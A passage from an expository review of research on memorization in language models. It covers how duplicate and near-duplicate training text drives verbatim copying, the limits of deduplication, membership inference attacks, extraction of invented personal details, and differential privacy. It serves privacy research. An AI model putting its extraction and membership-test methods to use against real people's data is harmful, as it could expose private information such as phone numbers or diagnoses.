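Carlini and colleagues also tested Lee and colleagues' models on passages with a known number of copies in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on data with repeated strings removed completed 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the original model. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies, and even after deduplication, passages with at least 408 copies were significantly more extractable than less repeated ones. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication software missed some copies because their wording differed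 slightly. If a passage has hundreds of copies and the software misses a small fraction of them, the model is still trained on it many times.

### Ten copies, a thousand times the output

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models produce training text without a prompt. They counted the copies of every 100-character string in the training data, generated a large amount of text, and calculated how often a string with a given number of copies would appear in generated text as long as the training data. A string with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one.

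This implies roughly a cube law over that range. If output grows as a power of the number of copies,

$$G(d) = G(1)\,d^{\,a}$$

then a tenfold increase in d gives a thousandfold increase in G when a = 3. Doubling the copies would multiply the output by eight.

Kandpal and colleagues compared this with a hypothetical model that has memorized its training data perfectly and outputs each passage in proportion to its frequency. That model would produce a passage that appears ten times in the data ten times as often as one that appears once, so its exponent is 1. Real models produced far less training text than the hypothetical one, especially text that appears only once, but their output rose much more steeply with the number of copies.

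Ten different passages with one copy each take up as much of a corpus as one passage with ten copies. The proportional model would copy equally from both. Under the cube law, the repeated passage accounts for 100 times as much copied output as the ten single passages together, so deleting nine of its copies prevents nearly all of the copying while removing very little text.

Kandpal and colleagues left the cause of the steep rise open. Part of the cause may be that a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.90, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. If repetition raises each to 0.99, the passage's probability is about 60%, over a hundred times higher. The rise can't continue forever, because a cube law would make the wedding advertisement, with its 61,036 copies, about 200 trillion times as frequent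 in a model's output as a passage with one copy.

The superlinear pattern held for different string lengths, model sizes and sampling methods. Kandpal and colleagues also found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the output at every level of duplication. Doubling the copies raises the exposure count by the same amount but, by the cube law, should increase the output eightfold. One possible reason for the difference is that passages with many copies are a different kind of text. If they are mostly menus and licences, they may be easier to memorize at any exposure count, and the curve would overstate the effect of adding copies to a given passage.

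Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples each from the original C4 model and the model trained without repeated strings. The original model's output contained 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from the training data, about 21 times as many as the other model's 68,090. Carlini and colleagues' prefix test had found only a threefold difference between the same kinds of model for passages with fewer than 35 copies, and no difference for the most repeated passages. That test gives the model the opening of a passage, whereas an unprompted model has to produce the opening itself. Deduplication may therefore make a model much less likely to start a training passage, but not much less able to continue one.

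### Setting the number of exposures

Comparing passages with different numbers of copies can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the kind of text. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning how many times the model trained on each passage. They took excerpts of 8,192 tokens from public-domain books, put 500 in each group, and trained on each group a fixed number of times between 1 and 128. The books made up 2% of an 83-billion-token corpus, and the rest was educational web pages.

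The table shows the longest exact continuation that each model produced from a 50-token prefix, with the number of excerpts that reached this length in parentheses. No model continued any excerpt exactly for 50 tokens after fewer than eight exposures.

| Model size | 8 exposures | 16 exposures | 32 exposures | 64 exposures | 128 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | none | 50 tokens (1) | 3,000 tokens (1) | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) |
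| 3 billion parameters | none | 500 tokens (4) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (3) |
| 8 billion parameters | 50 tokens (2) | 5,000 tokens (2) | 8,000 tokens (46) | 8,000 tokens (131) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After 128 exposures, the largest model could recite about half of the excerpts for 8,000 tokens, or many book pages. Xu and colleagues estimate that substantial copying begins at about 64 exposures for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. They extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three. A power law through their smallest and largest models gives about four. Three model sizes are weak evidence for either estimate.

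Copying also depended on where the prompt came from. All the excerpts began at the start of the model's context window, the stretch of text it processes at once. Prompts from the start of an excerpt triggered the most copying, and short ones often triggered more than long ones, which seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues took the prompt from slightly further into the excerpt, copying fell sharply, and longer prompts then increased it. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found the same dependence on the beginning of repeated excerpts in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

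Xu and colleagues then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with random text from other books and left the rest unchanged. They measured copying as the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the largest model scored 0.965 with the ordinary excerpts but 0.181 with the altered ones. Yet its perplexity on the unchanged part of the altered excerpts had fallen from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so the model had learned a great deal about this text that a copying test would not detect. A perplexity of 3.6 still means an average probability of only about 0.28 per token, which makes 500 correct tokens in a row practically impossible.

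Passages repeated on the web often appear in the middle of different pages, so their copies are less likely to line up in this way. The thresholds of 16 to 64 exposures may therefore be too low for these passages.

Memorization also depends on the size of the corpus and when the copies appear during training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a deduplicated corpus, choosing at random how often each appeared, from 0 to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of insertions, models trained on the larger corpus memorized less. In further runs, they inserted the texts only during particular phases of training and found that models could forget a text that appeared only early on.

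### Repetition and the kind of text

Some text is easier to memorize than other text with the same number of copies. Carlini and colleagues tested Google's T5 models, which learn by filling in missing tokens, and found that passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to memorize than passages with 159 to 196. Most of the passages with fewer copies were mainly whitespace.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, argue that redundancy, or how predictable a text is from its own context, may explain memorization better than surface features such as repetition. They split about 10,000 passages from The Pile into memorized and non-memorized groups by how well Pythia models continued them. In the largest model, the memorized group's average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions increased from 0 to 60.

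This is weak evidence that repetition is unimportant. If repetition pushes a passage over the line dividing the two groups, comparing passages within each group hides that effect. The memorized group also had almost no room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues' main result, that about 79% of memorized passages have low redundancy, is hard to interpret. Redundancy should fall as the tokens in a passage become more varied, but a sign in the paper's formula makes it rise. The reported averages of 4.15 to 4.45 also look like entropy in bits, a measure of variety that can reach 5 for a 32-token prefix. If Zhang and colleagues calculated entropy, "low redundancy" means repetitive text, and their result is that most memorized passages are repetitive. That reading would fit *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which found that code samples among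 Pythia's memorized passages often contain boilerplate.

### How much a model can store

A model has limited room for memorized text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room in bits. They compared the probability that a trained model gives a passage with the probability from a reference model, which stands for what anyone could predict from general knowledge of the language:

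$$\text{memorized bits} = \log_2 \frac{\max(p_{\text{trained}},\, p_{\text{reference}})}{p_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, the trained model has memorized 150 bits of it.

Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings to rule out general knowledge. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. As they added strings, the total a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

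In other experiments, capacity also grows in proportion to model size, but the figures are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimate 0.5 to 1 for random sequences of zeros and ones. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the data and the training method.

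Even at the highest figure, Lee and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models could store only about 675 megabytes, or 0.2% of the size of C4. The comparison is rough because text compresses well, but such a model can memorize only a small part of its corpus. Copies help determine which part, because storing a passage takes about the same number of bits however often it occurs, while memorizing it reduces training loss more with every copy. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where some sequences were much more frequent than others, models memorized the sequences roughly in order of frequency.

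Morris and colleagues repeated their measurements on web text, after removing the 1–2% of 64-token sequences that still had duplicates. With enough training text, the models completed passages word for word about as often whether or not they had seen them in training. The remaining matches were passages that a model could predict anyway, like those that GPT-2 completed for Carlini and colleagues. This is good evidence that a small model trained on plenty of data doesn't memorize the average passage that appears only once, but it may have memorized a few unusual ones without noticeably changing the average.

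Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorize faster as training goes on. In their 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many exposures, apparently because the model usually reached it later in training. When they replaced all the sequences partway through, accuracy fell to chance but recovered faster than it had risen at the start, and their largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after one exposure. These models were trained only on random sequences, so language models may behave differently. But if language models also become faster at memorizing, removing all but one copy of a passage won't always prevent them from reproducing it.

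## Why models still memorize text after deduplication

A model trained on deduplicated text can still reproduce passages word for word, often because it trains on them more than once. Deduplication misses slightly altered copies, and training for extra epochs repeats the remaining text. Models can also complete some passages that developers have deleted from the corpus altogether.

### Near-copies

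Carlini and colleagues suspected that altered copies kept the most repeated passages extractable after deduplication. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then continued training four small open models on these books for one epoch.

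Shilov and colleagues measured memorization with membership inference, which uses the probabilities a model gives a passage to judge whether the model trained on it. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted passage above a random passage that the researchers left out, so guessing would give 0.5. One copy gave a score of 0.61 and ten exact copies gave 0.96. The researchers trained models on every number of exact copies in between, so they could convert any score into an equivalent number of exact copies. In one run, an original and nine near-copies, each with ten changed tokens, had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each near-copy therefore had, on average, (6.36 − 1)/9, or about 0.60, of the effect of an exact copy.

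These are the averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | Value of each near-copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |

The other three models gave similar results. The paper's headline figure, that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, is for near-copies with about five changed tokens.

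If each near-copy is worth w exact copies, an original and its near-copies, n texts in all, have the effect of

$$n_{\text{eq}} = 1 + w\,(n-1)$$

exact copies. Suppose 40 pages carry the same 100-token notice with five tokens changed on each page after the first. With w = 0.78, they have the effect of about 31 exact copies, assuming the relationship holds beyond the ten copies that the experiment covered. Suffix-array software could easily miss all of them. Two changed tokens, one a third of the way through and the other two thirds, leave no matching string of 50 tokens.

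The figures in the table measure how well a model recognizes a passage, which is easier than reproducing it. Shilov and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. The average score was 0.11 after one exact copy, 0.20 after one exact copy and nine copies with ten tokens changed in each, and 0.34 after ten exact copies. Near-copies increased copying, but the typical continuation was far from the original even after ten exact copies.

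Near-copies are common in real corpora. SlimPajama's developers removed near-duplicate documents that made up half of the original text, leaving a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the corpus for similar text. Extrapolating from that sample, they estimated that the whole corpus held about 4,000 near-copies of each passage within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing repeated 50-token strings would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage within 20 edits. Many near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. A randomly chosen passage would have far fewer near-copies, but more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama have at least 1,000 exact copies.

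Near-copies also complicate studies that relate memorization to the number of exact copies. An earlier version of this research, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), examined repeated passages in The Pile, the corpus that Carlini and colleagues used. Almost 30% had at least one near-copy with at most four replaced tokens, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. A passage counted as having 100 copies may therefore have had the effect of nearly 200. If so, models need more exposures to memorize a passage than the exact counts imply.

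### Wording matters more than meaning

A near-copy helps a model memorize a passage mainly because it repeats the same tokens. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens with others that fit the context, each near-copy contributed 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Random replacements, which often made the sentence nonsensical, lowered this only to 0.54.

Paraphrases contributed less than garbled copies did. Those by GPT-4o were worth 0.34 of an exact copy, those by a Mistral model 0.21, and those by a Llama model 0.13. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more. A copy with 15 random replacements was worth 0.43, although it no longer made much sense. Imperial College London's summary of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, therefore overstates the result by listing "reworded" text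 among the variants that can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

This can be consistent with the finding in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that a text and its translation produce more similar gradients in stronger models, despite the apparent conflict. Gradients show how training on a text changes the model, while verbatim memorization requires the model to give one particular wording a higher probability than the alternatives. A paraphrase can make the original much easier to predict without making the model likely to generate it.

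Suppose a 100-token passage and its paraphrase differ in ten places, and a model trained on both assigns equal probability to the two wordings at each place. If it predicts every other token perfectly, its average loss on the passage is only about 0.07 nats per token, but it will reproduce the whole passage in only one of every 1,024 samples on average.

The two studies also used different models. Shilov and colleagues caution that large models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning than the small ones they tested. Relative to exact copies, near-copies increased memorization slightly more in their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, than in larger models of the same family. This fits the idea that weak models depend more on surface patterns. On present evidence, removing paraphrases is more likely to save computation than to prevent verbatim copying.

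### More than one pass over the corpus

Training for extra epochs can undo some of the effect of deduplication. The open Pythia models come in two versions at each size, one trained on The Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The deduplicated copy was smaller, so the models trained on it made about 1.5 passes over the data and saw roughly half of it twice.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile did so for 1.62% of about 146 million sequences, or about 2.4 million. The models trained on deduplicated data memorized only slightly less of their corpus. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the additional half pass through the deduplicated data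 may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

A rough calculation supports this for prompted copying. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the epochs roughly tripled the amount of training text that models produced. If half the corpus gets a second exposure, total copying should about double. That would cancel much of the threefold reduction Carlini and colleagues measured when prompting for passages with fewer than 35 copies, but only a small part of the tenfold reduction Lee and colleagues measured without prompts.

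Deduplication also didn't reduce copying in more open-ended output from the Pythia models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) collected a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searched the training data for matching strings of at least 50 tokens. It also estimated how many distinct matching strings each model would eventually produce.

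| Pythia model | Training data | Output that matched | Distinct strings found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Original | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters | Original | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters | Deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

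Both deduplicated models copied training text slightly more often than the originals, but the estimated totals of distinct copied text are nearly equal. Nasr and colleagues concluded from another comparison that the rate of copying is a poor guide to the total. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct training text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but ran out of new text sooner. The estimated totals are lower bounds, and often loose ones.

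The extra half pass probably can't explain this result alone, because it should have left most of a tenfold reduction intact. The choice of software probably doesn't explain it either, since Pythia's developers used MinHash, which alone gave Lee and colleagues a tenfold reduction on C4. Part of the difference may come from The Pile's different mix of sources, or from chance, since each comparison uses only one model per version of the data. The Pythia result suggests that the reduction on C4 may not carry over to other corpora.

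### Books, quotations and editions

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested whether 14 models with publicly downloadable weights had memorized any of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it could reproduce almost word for word when given the book's first few words.

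Deleting duplicate copies of a famous novel doesn't remove the passages that reviews, study guides and fan sites quote. MinHash usually keeps these pages, and suffix-array matching misses the shorter quotations.

It is less clear whether a model can assemble a long text from such pieces. When Shilov and colleagues cut passages into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the training data, a full set was equivalent to 0.48 of an exact copy, but this figure again comes from membership inference. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested reproduction directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained existing models on overlapping pieces of texts about 250 tokens long, with each piece surrounded by random tokens. The models mostly failed to reproduce the texts from 25-token pieces, and only some succeeded with 100-token pieces.

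Quotations probably help a model memorize a book's best-known lines, but reciting the whole book likely requires training repeatedly on long passages of it, through full copies, different editions or extra epochs.

Different editions may also explain why models sometimes reproduce a book with tiny changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how likely a model is to reproduce a 50-token continuation with at most five token edits. They could not check every variant, because two substitutions alone allow more than a trillion. Instead, they followed the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original, which gives a minimum estimate. They counted a passage as extractable if this sum was at least one in a thousand.

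By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could reproduce 240 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, and the 70-billion-parameter version could reproduce 4,324. For the larger model, 1,606 passages counted only because Cooper and colleagues allowed small edits. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact wording when sampling from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. Many edits were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions, or may have learned how spelling and punctuation vary.

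Tests that count only exact matches also missed a lot of copied Wikipedia text. The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, reproduced 0.61% of 10,000 training passages exactly under greedy decoding. When the test used sampling and allowed small edits, the share of extractable passages rose to 2.57%. The rate stayed near zero for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data was collected, so chance matches can't explain the increase.

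Most comparisons between original and deduplicated corpora count exact matches, so they can understate how much text a model still memorizes after deduplication. If the surviving copies of a passage differ in punctuation, a model may learn to produce a mixture of them. An exact-match test would count that mixture as a failure to copy, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

### Completing text that the corpus no longer contains

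Deduplication leaves at least one copy of a passage, and even deleting every copy doesn't always stop a model from completing it. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every document and found 151,598 passages where it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. In stricter versions of the experiment, they also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter string of tokens with one of the passages.

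| Matching string that led to deletion | Share of the corpus kept | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Models with about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The 40% applies only to passages the first model had already completed, and many were boilerplate, such as an automatic description of a surname page or a citation in a standard format.

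Near-copies explain much of this memorization. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text similar to a few of the passages that the new models still completed, and they found near-copies every time. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other pages also quoted it, but one replaced a few words with an ellipsis and another changed the capitalization. Neither matched all 50 tokens, so both stayed in the training data.

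As deletion became stricter, a larger share of the surviving completions were patterns that a model can continue without having memorized the passage, such as an alphabetical index or the ten times table. One was a numbered list of US presidents with their years in office, which a model can complete correctly if it has learned the names and dates from other pages. A verbatim match on that list is therefore at least partly evidence of factual recall.

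The experiment shows a problem with defining copies by n-gram overlap. Liu and colleagues examined a definition that counts a text as part of the training data if the two share at least one n-gram (a string of n consecutive tokens). The definition misses the altered quotations of the Sixth Amendment when n is 50, and although lowering n to 5 includes them, it also counts ordinary phrases as copies. This is why the strictest deletion removed almost a third of the corpus.

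No choice of n solves this, because someone can deliberately avoid whatever overlap the rule detects. Liu and colleagues made up to 2,000 altered versions of a text by replacing tokens at regular intervals or randomly changing the case of letters. In one test, half the tokens in each version were random, and no version shared two consecutive tokens with the original. A model with only 500 million parameters still learned to complete the original exactly. Larger models generally did better across the kinds of alteration.

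A long, distinctive completion is still good evidence that a model trained on something very close to the passage, but it doesn't prove that the corpus contained that exact text. The model may also have learned from the passage even if a search of the corpus finds no matching n-gram. A developer who needs to keep a model from reproducing a particular text therefore has to test the model's output as well as search the corpus.

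## Personal data, membership tests and privacy guarantees

A language model leaks private information when someone can use it to learn something about a person that they could not have learned had that person's data been left out of training. The obvious case is a model that outputs the data itself. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) gives an example in which someone types "My name is John Doe and my phone number and address are" and the model fills in the real ones.

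A model can also reveal that a text was in its training data without reproducing the text. Membership inference tests for this kind of leak. It hardly matters for a public web page, but if a hospital trains a model on letters to patients with one disease, showing that a patient's letter was in the training data reveals that patient's diagnosis.

It is easier to detect that a letter was in a model's training data than to extract its text. To reproduce the letter, the model has to give every token a high probability, but a membership test needs the model to predict the letter only slightly better than if it had not been trained on it.

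### How Kandpal and colleagues scored their tests

A membership test scores each text, and the person running it labels every text above some threshold a member. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real members, which raises the true positive rate, but also wrongly flags more non-members, which raises the false positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

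This area equals the chance that the test scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Shilov and colleagues used the same measure for near-copies. Suppose three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three non-members score 7, 3 and 2. The member has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Kandpal and colleagues studied an attack that generates a lot of text from a model and then uses membership scores to pick out the parts that came from the training data. Each score divides a measure of how easy the text is by the model's perplexity on it, so a high score means the model predicts the text surprisingly well. They tried three measures of easiness: the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model on the text, the text's length after zlib compression, and the original model's perplexity on the text in lowercase.

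All three scores were close to chance for generated passages that occurred only once in the training data, but the AUROC reached 0.90 for heavily repeated passages. The score based on another model was the best at nearly every number of copies.

A membership test that performs near chance on average can still identify some training texts. When Kandpal and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.1% of new passages were wrongly flagged, the best score caught about 10% of the passages that occurred once and up to 60% of heavily repeated ones. But only about one in a thousand generated passages was a copy, so a million would contain about 1,000 copies. If all of them came from texts that occurred once, the attacker would flag about 100 copies and about 1,000 new passages, with no easy way to tell them apart.

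Kandpal and colleagues also measured how well the scores could separate copied from new text in the output of the original C4 model and of the deduplicated one, which emitted about a twentieth as much training text:

| Measure of easiness | AUROC, original C4 | AUROC, deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of another model | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Length after compression | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity in lowercase | 0.86 | 0.68 |

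Deduplication clearly weakened two of the scores but hardly affected the one that compares the model with another trained on different data. That comparison roughly estimates how predictable the text would be to a model that had never seen it. Kandpal and colleagues also suspect that the few passages a deduplicated model still reproduces are unusual, which could make them easier to spot. In this experiment, deduplication greatly reduced how much text leaked, but an attacker could still recognize much of the text that still leaked.

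### Stronger tests on texts seen once

Low loss alone is poor evidence of membership. As *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains, some texts are easy for any model and others are hard, whether or not the model trained on them. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. It fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and compares how well the two curves explain the target model's loss:

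$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{loss} \mid \text{text in training data})}{p(\text{loss} \mid \text{text not in training data})}$$

Suppose reference models trained with the text have an average loss of 2.9 on it, those trained without it average 3.0, and both sets of losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.85 from the target model is then about 2.7 times as likely if the text was in its training data as if it wasn't, which is weak evidence that it was.

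*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these attacks work by training more than 4,000 models on samples of C4. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and most tests used 128 reference models. After one epoch, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend as models and their training data grew together. When the amount of data stayed fixed, larger models were more vulnerable. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%, so this attack was probably near its limit.

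A text seen once therefore leaves a detectable but usually faint trace. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly marked as members of one model's training data, 713 were members. Half the candidates were members, so random choice would have given about 500. Results for individual texts could flip with the order of the training data. Longer texts and those seen later in training tended to be easier to identify as members.

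None of those 713 texts was practically extractable. Even for the easiest one, someone who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the risk of a successful membership test and the risk of extraction, so a successful test is poor evidence that a model will reproduce the text.

Few outsiders could run such a test on a commercial model. Some newer methods need only one or two reference models, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still identifies the cost of retraining as the main obstacle to routine use. Studies of cheaper tests have sometimes reported an AUROC of about 0.8, but many of those results came from comparing texts written before a model's training cutoff with texts written after it. A test can do well on that comparison by recognizing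 dates and recent events, without detecting membership.

### Inserting invented people into the training data

The Hubble models allow a cleaner comparison because Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to insert into the training data. Each standard model has a matching perturbed model, trained in the same way except for the inserted texts. Each text was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer of these counts. To make the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the insertions. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

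The table gives the AUROC of a simple loss-based membership test, without reference models, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are texts of the same kind that were randomly assigned zero copies.

| Copies | Invented biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
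| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best of Wei and colleagues' four tests reached only 0.57 for biographies with one copy, which agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' result for single copies. In Wei and colleagues' data, the kind of text can't explain why scores rise with repetition, because the biographies that got more copies were chosen at random.

Wei and colleagues then tried to extract personal details from the models. Each invented biography gives a name, a nationality, a birthplace, a university, a birth date, an email address, an occupation and a random 32-character identifier. The three main types of prompt contained either all the biography text before the detail, only the name and nationality, or only the name. The model had to generate the detail or choose it from 10 candidates (15 for email addresses).

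With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right when the prompt gave the most context, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. The people best able to extract personal details are therefore those who already have most of the biography and have the least left to learn.

Results also varied by the type of detail. The models could often reconstruct email addresses from the name alone, though some of this may be guesswork, because the address in the paper's example is the person's first name at Gmail. Even standard models, which were not trained on the biographies, could partly guess nationality. The random identifier is a better test of memory. Models could generate it from the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, they continued with a generic statement.

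Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of each biography, written by GPT-4.1 mini, instead of exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered name-only questions more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. Software that removes only matching text would leave those paraphrases in place, so it offers little protection to someone whose details appear on many differently worded pages.

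Models can also reveal personal information indirectly. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs with invented usernames into training data, then asked models which of ten personality descriptions matched a given user. The models did little better than chance. When asked instead which of ten usernames matched a given description, the larger model was right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for random guessing.

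### Corpus size and timing

Hubble models trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every task, including the tests for personal details. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it alongside deduplication.

Hubble models could forget texts that appeared only early in training, but a model that saw the texts only in the last quarter of training memorized more than one that saw them spread throughout. This fits Hayes and colleagues' finding that texts seen later are more exposed.

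Wei and colleagues therefore advise putting sensitive data early in training. Developers can only do this with data they can identify, and once they have identified a private phone number, they could delete it instead. Early placement may be more useful for whole sources, such as old forums, that contain personal details but are too valuable to drop.

### The phone number on one page

Deduplication doesn't remove a private phone number in an old forum post. The evidence suggests that most models trained for one epoch on a large corpus would be unlikely to recite it. But that evidence is about typical texts, and the number's owner can't know whether the post is typical.

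Deduplication may even increase the risk to this number. If it halves the corpus and the developers add a second epoch to keep the amount of training the same, the model trains on the number twice instead of once. Pythia's developers did something similar when they added an extra half pass over their deduplicated data.

Hayes and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a small model. The membership test had an AUROC of 0.62 after the model trained once on a full dataset, and 0.74 after it trained twice on half of it. The second pass did not improve the test at very low false positive rates, so it may not have made the most confident identifications easier. Developers who use the compute saved by deduplication to train on new text, rather than to repeat the same data, would still expose the model to each text only once.

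Developers' own tests also measure averages. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports no personal information in the text that Google's Gemma 3 models had memorized. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of test on a later model, using about a million samples of 100 tokens each. The samples covered less than 0.001% of the 13 trillion tokens in the training dataset. A test of this size can show that leakage is rare, but it would almost certainly miss any particular forum post.

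Removing a detail after training is difficult too. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, and none could erase the chosen biographies without damaging its memory of similar ones it was meant to keep.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in only one record, and any set S of models that training might produce. The training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

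$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

The developer chooses the number ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 0, the record has no effect on the outcome. At ε = 0.1, including it can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. If an attacker started out 50% sure that the record was in the training data, even a perfect analysis of the model could make them at most 52% sure.

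This limit applies to every record, however unusual, a guarantee that deduplication can't offer. Developers usually achieve it by capping how much any one record can change the model's weights during training, then adding random noise to the total change so that the effect of a single record is hard to distinguish.

The guarantee is for one record, however, and copies count as separate records. Suppose k pages carry the same phone number. Let D₀ be the dataset with all of them and Dₖ the dataset with none, and remove the pages one at a time. Each removal costs another factor of e to the power ε:

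$$\Pr[A(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_2) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_k) \in S]$$

So a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k copies. At ε = 0.1, it weakens like this:

| Copies | Guarantee | Largest change in the probability of an outcome | Attacker's certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | at most 52% |
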